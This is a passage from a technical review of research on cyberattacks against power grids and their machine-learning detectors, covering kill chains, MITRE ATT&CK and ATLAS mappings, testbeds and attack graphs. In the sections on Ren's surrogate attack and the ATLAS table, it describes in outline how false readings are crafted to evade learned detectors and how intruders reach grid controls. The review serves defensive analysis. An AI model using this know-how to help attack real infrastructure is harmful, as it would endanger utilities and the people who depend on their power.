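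The experiments show that physical limits do not necessarily protect a detector, but because their data and tasks differ, they cannot show how much such limits weaken an attacker. Whether an attack is physically consistent also depends on the grid model. When Hoque and colleagues tested the DC attack against an AC estimator, it passed the bad-data check only as the attacker's knowledge of the layout approached 50 to 100 per cent.

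Partial knowledge can be worse for the attacker than very little. In a related test with the DC estimator, attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to detect because they made large, inconsistent changes. An intruder who had copied half of a utility's network diagrams might therefore do worse than one who made a small, crude change. An experiment that starts with full knowledge leaves out this period, when the attacker is vulnerable to detection.

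### Conditional and overall success

The success rates in these experiments are conditional: they show how often the attack works once the attacker has the assumed access. That is useful for a utility that wants to know how a model would perform after a break-in. To find the overall chance of success, the utility also needs the chance that an attacker gets that far:

overall success = sum over access levels of (chance of reaching the level × success at that level).

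Suppose an attack succeeds 95 per cent of the time with all channels, 40 per cent with ten and never with two. The table uses invented probabilities that an attacker reaches each level. Each attacker is counted only at the highest level reached, so the rows do not overlap.

| Highest access reached | Chance of reaching it | Success at that level | Contribution to overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
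| All channels | 2% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Ten channels | 10% | 40% | 4.0% |
| Two channels | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| No useful access | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.9% |

The headline figure of 95 per cent is about 16 times the overall success rate. Two thirds of the overall risk comes from attackers with ten channels, although their success rate is less than half the headline figure. Testing only full access would miss most of the risk in this example.

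Some success rates have a second condition. Ren and colleagues' 74 per cent success rate on the 30-bus grid excludes 742 of the 1,000 cases because the detector had already missed at least one attacked line without any false data. An attacker who only wanted the detector to miss a line would have succeeded in those cases anyway. A conditional rate can therefore exclude easy successes as well as failures.

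### Why the chances are hard to estimate

Utilities rarely announce failed intrusions, so researchers cannot use public incident reports to estimate an attacker's chance of reaching each access level. They often ask experts instead. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks to estimate how much AI helps attackers. Each model splits an attack into ATT&CK tactics and gives each tactic a chance of success, based on threat reports, past cases and expert review.

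For one of the models, nine security experts estimated the effect of AI in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They varied widely in how confident they were about their own uncertainty. Language models simulating experts gave similar probabilities but often lower estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and say they published them so that experts can identify where they disagree.

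*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes a similar weakness in attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder could take through a network. An expert usually builds the graph by hand, so it reflects that expert's assumptions. The review also describes Malcoda, a system that collects data from a company's security products and calculates risks automatically. Malcoda's test used a virtual business network, so it provides no evidence about the later steps an intruder would take to reach a grid's measurements.

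Small errors in these estimates matter. If the chance of reaching all channels in the example were 10 per cent instead of 2, overall success would rise from 5.9 to 13.5 per cent with no change to the machine-learning model.

The steps are also not independent. Suppose attackers have to pass three barriers, each of which would stop half of them on its own. If the results were independent, one attacker in eight would get through. But if the same skilled half passed every barrier, one in two would get through. Shared passwords have a similar effect, because one stolen login may open several systems.

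Success at the final step can also depend on the earlier ones. An intruder who spends months inside the network can collect more training data, but staff also have more time to notice the intrusion. Someone who takes over a SCADA server might gain write access, the grid's layout and the detector's outputs at once. Multiplying the chance of reaching that server by the success rate for an attacker with less knowledge would underestimate the overall chance of success.

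### What detector tests leave out

Missing stages also affect evaluations of defences. If a detector is trained and tested only on normal readings and the final false ones, the results cannot show whether it would notice an intruder earlier. Hoque and colleagues showed how much this can matter using a simulated 14-bus grid. They gave a detector network-traffic data, residuals from the physical readings, or both, and measured the share of attacks it caught at a false-alarm rate of about 6 per cent.

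| Data available to the detector | Attack that disturbs traffic patterns | Crude change to readings | Change that fits the grid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Physical residuals | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

Results of 6 or 7 per cent are no better than chance, so a study that tested only changes that fit the grid model would find no benefit from monitoring network traffic. In this test, the same monitoring caught every attack that disturbed traffic patterns, as an intruder might do while preparing to alter readings. However, the traffic was simulated and the disturbance was easy to detect, so the perfect scores do not predict performance at a utility.

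Hoque and colleagues also used a recorded dataset that includes signs of intrusion from password guessing, a backdoor and a reverse shell (which gives an attacker remote control of a computer). Their combined detector's F1 scores for these classes ranged from 0.93 to 0.98. However, each class came from a separate recording session that lasted only minutes, so the detector may have learned to recognise the session instead of the attack.

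A real intrusion can last for months, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. On real substation traffic, Hoque and colleagues' network detector raised a false alarm in 2.4 per cent of two-minute periods, or about 17 a day and more than 1,500 in three months. Staff could easily overlook a few genuine warnings among them.

Small chances of catching each early step can combine into a large chance of catching the attack. Suppose one detector catches 60 per cent of final data changes but no earlier steps. Another catches only 30 per cent of final changes, but has a 20 per cent chance of catching each of five earlier steps. If these chances are independent, the second detector catches 77 per cent of attacks, and 67 per cent before the attacker changes any data. A test that covers only the final change would rank the first detector higher.

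The speed at which an attacker makes the final change also matters. Hoque and colleagues compared two tests on a 118-bus grid as an attacker gradually shifted an estimated voltage angle. One test checks for sudden changes over time, and the other checks whether the grid's estimated state resembles past normal states. At 0.05 degrees per step, the first test caught 82 per cent of attacks and the second caught all. At 0.02 degrees per step, the first caught 14 per cent and the second 48 per cent.

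Moving slowly requires persistence, because the attacker has to keep write access throughout. At 0.02 degrees per step, a shift of 4 degrees takes 200 steps, or almost 17 hours if each step is a five-minute state estimate. Haider and colleagues rely on a similar delay in ROAM, where the attacker has to spread the injection over several steps to stay within operating limits, which gives the defence time to reshuffle the sensor labels. An experiment that applies the whole change at once leaves out the attacker's advantage from moving slowly and the time the defender gains to respond.

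### Which way the bias runs

Omitting stages overstates the threat when the experiment gives the attacker something that would be hard to obtain, or removes a check that the false data would have to pass. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) compares adversarial attacks on image classifiers with attacks on detectors of false grid data. Stronger alterations quickly fool an image classifier, but on the grid they trigger the bad-data check before they have a good chance of fooling the detector.

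The technical report also finds that changes that help an attack evade the detector generally reduce its physical effect. Ren and colleagues' success rates are probably too high because they involve no bad-data check. This concern applies less to PCGAN, which got past one standard bad-data check in 83 per cent of cases and another in 86 per cent.

An experiment can also understate the threat, because an intruder with the assumed access may have easier options than falsifying data. Elias and colleagues tested one such option, blocking a region's measurements and disconnecting a line. An experiment that allows only changes to readings would miss this attack.

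An intruder might also disable a detector or read its alarm settings from a server, but most experiments do not include these options. Attackers can also choose where to strike, but Haider and colleagues fixed the list of accessible controllers on the 118-bus grid before optimising the attack, because optimising both together would have taken too much computation. They point out that a better choice of controllers could cause more damage within the same budget. Their results may therefore understate the damage that the access allows. They may also overstate how easily an attacker could time the attack.

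A change in ranking matters more to anyone choosing between models or defences than an error that affects all of them equally. In Islam and colleagues' results for the general attack, the ranking changed with the number of sensors the attacker had. The LSTM missed fewer cases than the random forest at 9 and 26 sensors, but more at 52 and 87. The difference at nine sensors is small compared with the variation between the three runs, but the reversal between 26 and 52 is clearer.

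An attacker's level of access can also change how attacks compare. Islam and colleagues score each attack by multiplying the error it causes in estimated loads by its chance of escaping the learned detectors. With access to all 87 sensors, PCGAN scores 23.9 per cent and RL-iGAN scores 22.4 per cent, which makes them look almost equally dangerous. With fewer sensors, RL-iGAN's score is close to zero, while PCGAN still scores 13.3 per cent with only nine. A utility that tested its detectors against attackers with full access might spend as much effort on RL-iGAN as on PCGAN, although only PCGAN works for an attacker with limited access.

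Under the invented access levels, this could affect the choice between two defences. Suppose the first cuts the attack's success from 95 to 20 per cent when the attacker has access to all channels, but does nothing when the attacker has access to ten. The second leaves success with all channels at 95 per cent but cuts success with ten from 40 to 10 per cent. The first looks far better in an experiment with full access, but it reduces overall success only from 5.9 to 4.4 per cent, while the second reduces it to 2.9 per cent. If the chance of reaching all channels were 10 per cent instead of 2, the first defence would be better.

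## Justified omissions and the frameworks' own gaps

A blank in a mapping means that a paper contains no evidence for a stage, but the omission may be justified. Some papers leave out the intrusion because they study what happens after it, and some attacks never enter the utility's network. Other blanks occur because the frameworks have no entry for certain kinds of work.

### Testing the last line of defence

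When security researchers assume a breach, they suppose that all the earlier defences have failed so that they can test whether the last one works. An engineer testing a sprinkler similarly lights a fire without first estimating how likely one is.

In *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025) explicitly exclude attacks that ordinary security measures would stop and consider only cases in which "all other defenses have failed". They study instability attacks, in which an attacker reads a quantity at one point on the grid and uses it to drive a quantity at another. This creates an unintended feedback loop, and the resulting swings can grow until equipment disconnects.

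The proposed remedy is load shedding, or deliberately cutting off some customers. Operators usually choose those customers in advance from the grid's layout. Tackett and colleagues use a simulated 14-bus grid to show why a fixed choice can fail. Two attacks write to the same quantity at bus 9, but one reads from bus 5 and the other from a generator. Cutting off the load at bus 6 stops the first attack but makes the second worse.

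Their system therefore waits until the attack begins to choose which load to cut off. An alarm fits oscillations to the most recent measurements and reports any that are growing. A neural network then uses ten seconds of measurements to predict whether cutting off one candidate load would steady the grid.

The network classified 92 per cent of 2,561 test cases correctly, but a model that always predicted failure would have scored 77 per cent, because cutting off the load failed in 1,962 of them. It matters more to an operator that the network was right about 95 per cent of the loads it recommended and found 68 per cent of the loads that would have worked.

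None of these results depends on how the attacker got in, so adding a phishing email to the simulation would not have changed them. The experiments support the conclusion that the best load to cut depends on the attack, and that a learned model can often find it if the measurements have not been falsified. They do not show how often such attacks will happen, or whether a utility should spend its money on this system instead of on better remote-access security. They also do not support the paper's closing remark that hostile powers' use of instability attacks "seems inevitable".

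A worst-case assumption also has to be consistent, but Tackett and colleagues assume an attacker who is very good at gaining access and rather weak afterwards. The attacker has compromised at least two nodes, and the operator doesn't know which ones. The network still receives true measurements from every node, although someone who controls a node might also falsify what it reports. The researchers consider widespread falsification impractical on a large grid and leave the effect of a single false sensor to future work.

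They also assume that load shedding mostly still works, because the attacker needs the same communications to keep the feedback loop running. This is only partly convincing, since an attacker might keep the links the loop needs and block others.

Two practical limits are unrelated to the intrusion. The system needs detailed measurements from the whole grid, but a SCADA system that polls every five seconds would collect only two or three readings from each device in the ten-second window. Only about half of the combinations of attack and load produced usable data, partly because the simulation software failed on some of the others. If it failed more often on the most violent attacks, the reported scores are too high.

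A worst-case test should let an attacker with full access choose which sensors to alter, because altering all of them can make the attack easier to detect. Islam and colleagues' PCGAN attack, for example, was easiest to detect when the attacker altered every sensor.

Assuming that the attacker already has access usually makes a test of a defence harder, so a good result is stronger evidence, but it makes an attack easier to demonstrate, so a successful attack is weaker evidence. The intrusion should be coded "assumed" in both kinds of paper, because the code describes the evidence. A separate column for each paper's purpose would show which omissions were deliberate and what claim they have to support.

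### Attacks that go around the utility

Attackers can bypass Stage 1 through exposed control equipment or with information from another company. Assante and Lee mention BlackEnergy malware campaigns that tried the first route.

These two situations need different codes. An exposed controller removes the need for most of Stage 1. When the information comes from a supplier, someone has still carried out an intrusion, but against the supplier rather than the utility. Assante and Lee describe attackers who break into a supplier to get engineering files or the supplier's remote link to the control system. A mapping should therefore have one line for the utility's network, coded "not needed", and another for the supplier's.

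An attacker can also get in through hardware. *Enhancing the MITRE ATT&CK® Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Mc Cabe and Houmb, 2026) describes an implant, designed by Zhang and Zonouz, that fits on a controller's circuit board and takes instructions over a mobile phone network. The attacker does not need to go through the utility's computers but must install the implant on the board, either by visiting the site or by tampering with the controller before delivery.

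The table compares these routes with two that matter for grid machine-learning models and demand.

| Route | What the attacker can skip | What the attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed controller | Entry through the business network | Find the device, learn what it controls, and complete Stage 2 |
| Supplier | Entry through the utility's own defences | Complete Stage 1 at the supplier, then Stage 2 |
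| Hardware implant | Movement through the utility's networks | Install the implant, communicate with it, and complete Stage 2 |
| Customers' devices | The utility's IT and OT networks | Gain control of many devices, coordinate them, and show an effect on the grid |
| Outside data for a forecast | The utility's IT and OT networks | Alter the data at their source, learn how the forecast responds, and show an effect on operation |

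In an invented example, a utility's model predicts 300 MW less demand for each degree of warmer winter weather, and an attacker makes the forecast temperature two degrees too high. The utility then plans for 600 MW less than its customers will use. The attacker never accesses the utility's network, so every Stage 1 step on that network is "not needed".

Even if the weather data are public, changing them requires access to the weather service or to the connection that delivers its data. A paper that omits this step has assumed an intrusion at the weather service. The development, testing and execution stages also still apply. The attacker has to know how the model responds to temperature, and operators see the actual demand as it arrives and can call on reserve power stations. A 600 MW forecasting error might therefore cause a blackout on a bad day and only extra cost on most others.

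An attacker can also avoid the utility by controlling customers' equipment. For example, an attacker could switch on 100,000 electric heaters that each draw 2 kW, adding 200 MW of demand at once. This uses the heaters' ordinary on-off function, so the "install or modify" step may be unnecessary.

Management and enablement is usually a minor part of an academic threat model, but here it becomes the main difficulty. The attacker has to control 100,000 devices at once, either by compromising them one by one or by taking over the manufacturer's servers. A paper that begins with "the attacker controls 100,000 heaters" therefore makes a large assumption about the heaters, though none about the utility. Almost all of MITRE's industrial matrix would also be blank for such a paper because household heaters are not industrial control equipment, so the blanks would be little indication of the research's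 quality.

### Attacks that nobody has observed

A new attack may have no ATT&CK entry because MITRE lists only observed behaviour. A blank for an attack on a grid model could mean only that no investigator has reported one yet. False data are hard to notice, so attacks that use them might happen for years before anyone could add an entry.

In one response to this limit, López-Morales and colleagues added six techniques in their survey, *SoK*. They followed MITRE's guidelines, which require each technique to have a matching tactic and an example of its use. The survey works through one of the six, Exfiltration over Covert Channel, in full.

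Its example is the motor-noise attack mentioned earlier, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues designed. The malware can send out passwords and settings while the industrial process stays stable, so operators see nothing wrong. The proposed entry has the same fields as one of MITRE's:

| Field | Content of the proposed entry |
|---|---|
| Tactic | Exfiltration |
| Assets | Field controllers, RTUs, PLCs and IEDs |
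| Defences bypassed | Traffic filtering and tools that look for data leaving the network |
| Example | A research paper from 2018 |
| Mitigation | Reduce the spread of wireless signals, with limited or no effect |
| Detection | Blank |

The entry's example is an experiment, whereas MITRE would list an incident. MITRE would also have to add a column to the official matrix before it could add the technique, because its 12 industrial tactics do not include Exfiltration. López-Morales and colleagues said in 2024 that they were working with MITRE to include their findings.

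Even a carefully written entry can be hard to apply. The survey's summary table appears to list the motor attack under side channels instead of covert channels. This affects the mapping because only a covert channel needs malware on the device to send the data, which means an earlier step must have installed it.

MITRE has a reasonable case for its rule. Defenders use ATT&CK to decide what to protect against first, and experiments vary in how much they prove. Of the survey's 119 attack methods, researchers had tested 95 on a single model of controller. López-Morales and colleagues found public source code for only 19 papers, and when they asked 91 authors for it, three shared something. A catalogue that accepted every published attack would list results that nobody has repeated alongside techniques that have caused power outages.

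Labelling techniques by the strength of their evidence would let a framework include academic attacks while keeping them distinct from observed threats. MITRE already does this in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Version 5.0.0 added a Technique Maturity field, which uses "Feasible" for techniques that researchers have shown to work in an academic setting. Users who care only about observed threats can ignore those entries. Mc Cabe and Houmb point out that EMB3D, MITRE's threat model for embedded devices, also accepts laboratory demonstrations and theoretical research.

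The maturity field is based on all the known evidence for a technique, whereas a coverage code applies to only one step in one paper. A step that a paper merely assumes should therefore be coded "assumed", even if the technique is well documented. Until the industrial matrix has a similar field, coders should write "no entry exists" where the catalogue has a gap, so that readers do not mistake it for an omission by the researchers.

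### What the grid does next

The ICS Cyber Kill Chain ends when the attacker executes the attack, and ATT&CK ends with a list of impacts. Neither models what physically happens in the grid afterward. If an attacker opens three breakers, the effect may be a brief local outage or the collapse of a regional grid, depending on how the rest of the system responds.

Presekal and colleagues extend the sequence in their Advanced Cyber-Physical Power System kill chain. Its first four stages gather steps from older frameworks, and the last two are new.

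| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| A. Preparation | The attacker researches the target and builds tools |
| B. Entry to the IT system | The attacker gets in, obtains logins and higher permissions, and avoids security software |
| C. Main attack on IT and OT | The attacker secures a foothold, explores, moves between systems and copies data |
| D. Engagement with the physical system | The attacker obstructs recovery and sends harmful commands |
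| E. Cascading failure and blackout | The disturbance spreads through the grid |
| F. Social impact and restoration | People lose services, and engineers repair the control system and restart the grid |

Stage E has seven steps. The attack first disconnects equipment or changes its settings, which causes overloads, low voltage or swings in power. Operators and automatic systems then try to contain the disturbance. If they fail, more equipment disconnects in a slow cascade until the grid passes a point of no return. The grid then collapses too quickly for anyone to control, and a blackout follows.

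The defender carries out the containment step, which is unusual in a kill chain. Load shedding fits this step, so a reader could map the work by Tackett and colleagues here. The two older frameworks have no suitable row for it.

Restoration gets its own stage because engineers can't switch a grid back on all at once. They have to begin with power stations that can start without outside electricity, then gradually reconnect generators and customers while keeping supply and demand in balance. Presekal and colleagues report that full restoration took 48 hours after the 2003 blackout in North America and 12 hours after the one in Italy that year. Neither blackout was caused by a cyberattack, and after an attack engineers may also have to work with a control system they can't trust.

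To show a complete sequence, the researchers connected a simulation of a 39-bus grid to an emulated communications network with 27 substations. The attacker opens three breakers at one substation, which disconnects three transmission lines. A flood of network traffic delays the operators' commands to close the breakers again.

The grid holds together for a while, but its voltages begin to oscillate. Protective relays disconnect more lines because of low voltage and high current. Groups of generators then swing against each other, and two of them shut down after the frequency changes by more than 2 Hz per second for over half a second. Automatic load shedding prevents a total collapse, but the commands at a single substation still leave 12 busbars without power and cut 2,285 MW of supply to customers.

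Presekal and colleagues say that operators would normally close the breakers quickly, so their argument depends on the flood of traffic. They don't report a run without the flood, so the results cannot show how much of the blackout it caused. Their scenario also includes a phishing email, a compromised database server and stolen logins, but they present measurements only of the network traffic and the grid. Execution therefore counts as "simulated", and the intrusion as "argued" at best.

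The framework has 23 steps, nine more than the researchers count in ATT&CK for ICS. They divide nine by 14 to get 0.64 and present this as an improvement in identifying the stages of an attack, but the ratio measures only the number of labels. When they applied the framework to the Ukrainian attacks of 2015 and 2016, the rows for cascading failure and the point of no return stayed empty because nobody had published the necessary grid measurements.

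It also drops the older model's separate testing step and puts tool building in Stage A, before the attacker enters. Assante and Lee put the main development work after the first intrusion because it depends on stolen data about one particular plant. These changes are surprising because Presekal and colleagues attribute the limited effect of the 2016 attack mainly to malware that did not work as intended, and say its makers should have tried it on real SCADA equipment.

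The extra stages are more useful for academic papers than for incidents, since a simulated grid can supply every measurement. They expose omissions at the end of an attack as well as at the beginning. Most of Stage E would be "assumed" for any paper that ends with a wrong state estimate, including the PCGAN and ROAM experiments, because neither followed the false data through to the grid's physical response.

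### What practitioners want from ATT&CK

Mc Cabe and Houmb studied the same gap using the record of four Russian hacking groups. They expected to find attacks aimed directly at the physical layer, such as sensors and actuators, but found none. The groups typically entered through business computers and moved towards the controls. The researchers then looked for aspects of those attacks that ATT&CK for ICS describes poorly, proposed six changes, and discussed them with four security professionals.

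| Proposed change | What it would cover | Response in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Societal impact | Harm to public services or human safety | All four agreed that it was relevant |
| Cascading effect | A disturbance that spreads through connected infrastructure | General support, with doubts about its likelihood |
| Exploit process control (a new tactic) | Use of knowledge about a process to disrupt it | Three in favour, two of them strongly |
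| State manipulation | Changes to a key physical quantity, such as grid frequency | One in favour, others found it unclear |
| Inhibit recovery | Damage intended to delay restoration | All four agreed that it was important |
| Clearer boundary between control systems and the physical process | Where existing entries on device signals belong | Few opinions |

Mc Cabe and Houmb conclude that four of the six have support, the exceptions being state manipulation and the boundary question. Four interviews are weak evidence, especially since all the participants came from Norway. The researchers also judged for themselves, from the discussion, how strongly each participant agreed, and they describe the study as exploratory.

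The participants' comments before hearing the proposals may be more revealing. They wanted more detail about how attackers carry out each technique, more on mitigations, and closer links between the industrial and Enterprise matrices. One participant used only the Enterprise matrix because the equipment in question mostly ran Windows. Another complained that ATT&CK concentrates on IT attacks and is of limited value for understanding threats to physical processes and embedded systems. Since it preceded the proposals, that complaint supports the case for new physical entries.

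Two of the four supported changes would also conflict with MITRE's rule about observed behaviour. Inhibit recovery has clear precedents, since the attackers in Ukraine wiped computers and damaged communication devices. The researchers' evidence for cascading effects is the blackouts in Texas in 2021 and Spain in 2025, which they say nobody has attributed to a cyberattack. They call the exploitation of process control more conceptual. They suggest building decoy control systems with realistic simulated processes to observe what intruders try to do.

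An attacker sends the same command whether a substation supplies a hospital or an empty warehouse, so an entry for societal impact would describe the victims. It could help a utility set priorities, but a mapper would learn nothing from it about what the attacker had to do.

### Attacks on the model itself

When an attack targets a learned model, MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) covers the attacker's steps that ATT&CK for ICS leaves out. MITRE organized it like ATT&CK, with tactics, techniques and case studies.

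MITRE ATLAS is changing even faster than ATT&CK. Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, had 15 tactics and 66 techniques. By November, version 5.1.0 had 16 tactics and 84 techniques, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI that also mentions version 5.4.0 in February 2026. Cunningham (2026) describes a further expansion in May, which added techniques, case studies and a filter for technique maturity. Some of the recent additions concern AI agents, which have little in common with a detector of false meter readings.

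ATT&CK is beginning to cover AI. In version 20, MITRE expanded the Enterprise matrix with techniques that target or use AI. That release's new industrial techniques concern either execution or command and control, so mapping an attack on an AI model used in the grid still requires ATLAS.

The attack by Ren and colleagues, mapped earlier, shows how the two fit together. The attacker trains a surrogate of a detector on the detector's past outputs, then uses the surrogate to choose false readings that hide disconnected lines. The ATLAS names below come from the 2025 editions.

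| Step | ATT&CK for ICS | ATLAS | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain past readings and detector outputs | Network Sniffing | AI Artifact Collection | Assumed |
| Train the surrogate | No entry | Create Proxy AI Model | Simulated |
| Search for false readings that deceive it | No entry | Craft Adversarial Data | Simulated |
| Check the result before use | No entry | Verify Attack | Simulated |
| Block measurements from the target area | Block Operational Technology Message: Reporting Message | No close match | Simulated |
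| Get the false readings into the data channels | Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message | No close match | Assumed |
| Make the detector miss an altered line | Manipulation of View | Evade AI Model | Simulated |

ATLAS has names for the three steps that contain most of the researchers' original work and do not appear on the industrial matrix, but it does not describe the grid. Craft Adversarial Data would cover both a change of the form Hc, which passes the residual test, and a crude edit that sets off the alarm. A mapper has to note separately whether the change passes the test and how many meters the attacker has to control, because the entry records neither.

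Two steps have entries in both catalogues, so adding the totals would count them twice. Using ATLAS alone would make the attack look almost fully worked out, because four of the five steps with an ATLAS entry are simulated. But two of the four steps with an industrial entry are assumed, namely access to the detector's records and access to the grid's data.

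## Experiments and reporting that cover more stages

Researchers can cover more stages in a mapping by building more of the system that an attack passes through. Three studies published between 2023 and 2025 did this with virtual machines, substation hardware and a simulated distribution grid. Each follows an attack through several linked steps but still begins with an intruder who already has some access.

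### False database entries that reached a generator

In *Analysing a multi-stage cyber threat and its impact on the power system*, Al Homoud, Barpanda and colleagues (2025) followed falsified data from a utility's database to a generator's output. Four virtual machines represented the utility's control centre, its buffer network, a field site and a balancing authority (the organisation that matches generation to demand across a region). The field site ran a real-time simulation of a 9-bus grid with three generators.

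The intruder got into the database and changed the recorded output of one generator from 126 to 175 MW. The utility's server passed the false figure on to the balancing authority, which calculated a new target for the generator:

new target = reported output − 2 × area control error × participation factor.

The area control error measures how far the area's frequency and power exchanges are from plan. The participation factor is the generator's share of the correction, which the researchers set to 1. When the error is close to zero, as it was here, the formula returns roughly the reported output. The false report therefore led to a genuine order, and the generator went to 175 MW.

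The simulated frequency then fell almost to zero, jumped above 100 Hz and never settled. The experiment covered the final stage of the attack, but its result is weak evidence of how a real grid would respond, because the model lacked the generator controls that normally hold the frequency steady. After the researchers reconfigured the simulated generation control, an order to raise the same generator from 178 to 200 MW moved the frequency only from 60 to 60.017 Hz. This 22 MW increase was less than half the size of the earlier change, but that difference cannot explain why the frequency responded so differently.

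Intrusion detection software flagged 8 of about 3,300 network packets, all during the break-in to the database, before the generator's output changed. The researchers had written the alarm rules with this attack in mind, so detection was easy. To study the worst case, they then assumed that nobody acted on the alarms.

They also assumed the reconnaissance and the entry to the business network. Their label for the third stage, lateral movement, is doubtful because the intruder doesn't gain access to another machine. The utility's own server reads the false data from the database and reports them.

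### A two-stage attack on substation hardware

Akbarzadeh, Erdodi and colleagues (2024), in *Two-stage advanced persistent threat (APT) attack*, ran an eight-step attack on real Siemens substation equipment, including a protective relay, with a program simulating the control room. In the first four steps, the team gathered information, first by listening silently and then by active probing. In the other four, they used tools built from that information to interfere with the substation's devices, send false breaker commands and cut the link to the control room.

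The most informative result was unplanned. The team tried to give the devices a false time, which the network equipment did not pass on. But the genuine time signals stopped too, and the relay entered a blocked state and stopped acting on messages. The substation's gateway continued to accept false breaker commands while the relay was blocked. A simulation would have reproduced this only if its programmers had already known how the devices behave without a time signal.

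The hardware also showed what a defender might notice at each step. Short-term listening left no trace, but later steps produced signs such as an unexpected extra clock and repeated connection resets.

Akbarzadeh and colleagues write that the combined attack causes severe damage, but their evidence consists of device messages and network traffic, with no damaged breaker or disturbed grid. They assume the attacker has local access, perhaps through an insider. They also did not take any data out of the substation, which an attacker who builds tools elsewhere would have to do.

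They defend assuming local access by arguing that attackers usually enter such systems physically. Stuxnet entered this way. In the Ukrainian and Polish intrusions, however, the entry routes investigators could establish were emails, remote-access accounts and internet-facing gateways.

### Communication network and grid in one simulation

In *Comprehensively Analyzing the Impact of Cyberattacks on Power Grids*, Bader, Sen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 36 papers on the effects of grid attacks and found only one that evaluated both the communication network and the grid. They built a simulator, Wattson, that combines the two. It runs real communication software on an emulated network and uses a power-flow program to recalculate the grid whenever a command changes it.

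The researchers first checked Wattson against a small laboratory grid with solar inverters and a battery. The simulated power values matched the laboratory measurements, apart from brief dips of about 4 kW that appeared only on the real equipment. They then simulated a suburban distribution grid with 475 electrical components and 119 RTUs.

In the false data attack, the intruder sat between the control centre and four of the RTUs and recorded their traffic for a minute. The intruder then shut down two renewable power plants and replaced their readings with values that continued the recorded pattern. The plants' real output fell almost to zero, while the control centre still received readings of 0.69 and 1.47 MW.

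These figures did not fit readings from neighbouring sites, which were outside the intruder's small write set. The state estimator accounted for the mismatch with more than 2 MW of extra demand at another bus, roughly the amount of generation that had disappeared. An operator who trusted the estimate might have cut off customers in the wrong place. Bader and colleagues do not report whether a bad-data check would have raised an alarm.

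In another test, the attacker flooded two RTUs with traffic. Those two kept working almost normally, but the traffic overloaded a link that 51 other RTUs relied on and cut them off. A model that represents an attack only as a list of changed readings could not have predicted which RTUs would lose their connection, because that depended on the network's layout.

Wattson calculates the steady state the grid reaches after each change, so it cannot show frequency swings like those in the 9-bus experiment. The threat model assumes the attacker gains access to the network through an unstaffed substation or a phishing email, but neither route was tested.

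### What the experiments cost and what they still assume

| | Database experiment | Substation experiment | Wattson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Assumed | Assumed: local access | Assumed |
| Later Stage 1 work | Demonstrated: access to the database | Demonstrated: reconnaissance. Assumed: carrying data out | Simulated: recording of traffic |
| Delivery of false data or commands | Demonstrated between virtual machines | Demonstrated on hardware | Simulated in an emulated network |
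| Effect on the grid | Simulated, with doubtful frequency results | Not measured | Simulated, without frequency swings |

Hardware is hard for other teams to reproduce. In *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments*, Pramadi, Spyridopoulos and Kumar (2026) point out that real-time grid simulators are expensive and require special training. Wattson is open-source, and Bader and colleagues ran their scaling tests on a single machine with 64 processor cores. Like Akbarzadeh and colleagues, they withheld their attack code as a sensible precaution, so anyone who wants to check either set of results has to rebuild the attacks.

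Pramadi and colleagues also reviewed earlier testbeds and found that most represent only the operational side. Their own virtual testbed, SIMPLE-ICS, runs a campaign modelled on BlackEnergy from a compromised business network, through stolen logins and movement between machines, to a simulated industrial process. This covers the entry that the three grid studies assume. But the researchers set up the business network themselves, so a successful crossing shows that such a route can exist, not that any particular utility has one.

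Staged experiments also compress time. The real grid intrusions lasted days or months, but the database attack took minutes, and in *Towards a Comprehensive Framework for Cyber-Incident Response Decision Support in Smart Grids* (2024), a simulated intruder completes the whole kill chain in ten simulation steps. An experiment this short can show that the stages connect, but not whether an intruder would stay unnoticed long enough to collect the data needed to attack a learned model.

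### Attack graphs

An attack graph covers the early stages without any equipment. Each node is a position that the attacker has reached, such as control of an office computer, and each edge is an action that leads from one position to the next. *An Integrated Cyber-Physical Risk Assessment Framework for Worst-Case Attacks* (2023) explains that an edge can carry either a probability or the time the action takes. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing a path is the product of its edges:

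P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

In an example path with three edges and made-up probabilities, the attacker enters the business network, crosses into the OT network and gains write access to the control centre's readings.

| Case | Enter business network | Cross into OT network | Gain write access | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 3% |
| Middle edge doubled | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 6% |
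| Every edge halved | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.4% |
| Every edge doubled | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 24% |

Doubling the estimate for any one edge doubles the result. An expert who is right to within a factor of two on every edge can only place the result between 0.4 and 24 per cent, a 64-fold range. Under the starting estimate, a better detector that cut the attack's conditional success rate from 95 to 80 per cent would lower the overall chance of success from 2.9 to 2.4 per cent, a change far smaller than the uncertainty about the intrusion.

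The numbers on the edges usually come from software vulnerability databases. *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) divides a vulnerability's severity score by ten, so 8.8 becomes a probability of 0.88. Three edges with scores of 8.8, 7.8 and 6.5 would give a path probability of 0.45. But severity is a poor substitute for probability because attackers may ignore a severe weakness.

*An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (Miranda, Banjar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates from data how likely attackers are to exploit a known vulnerability. That estimate suits the graph better, but it describes attackers in general rather than one intruder at one utility. Neither score covers stolen passwords, which attackers used in several of the real grid intrusions. Analysts can add "artificial vulnerabilities" for such cases, but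 someone then has to choose a score for each one.

They applied their method to a Siemens reference design for a water-treatment plant. To combine several paths to the same device, they used

P(target) = 1 − (1 − P(path 1)) × (1 − P(path 2)) × …,

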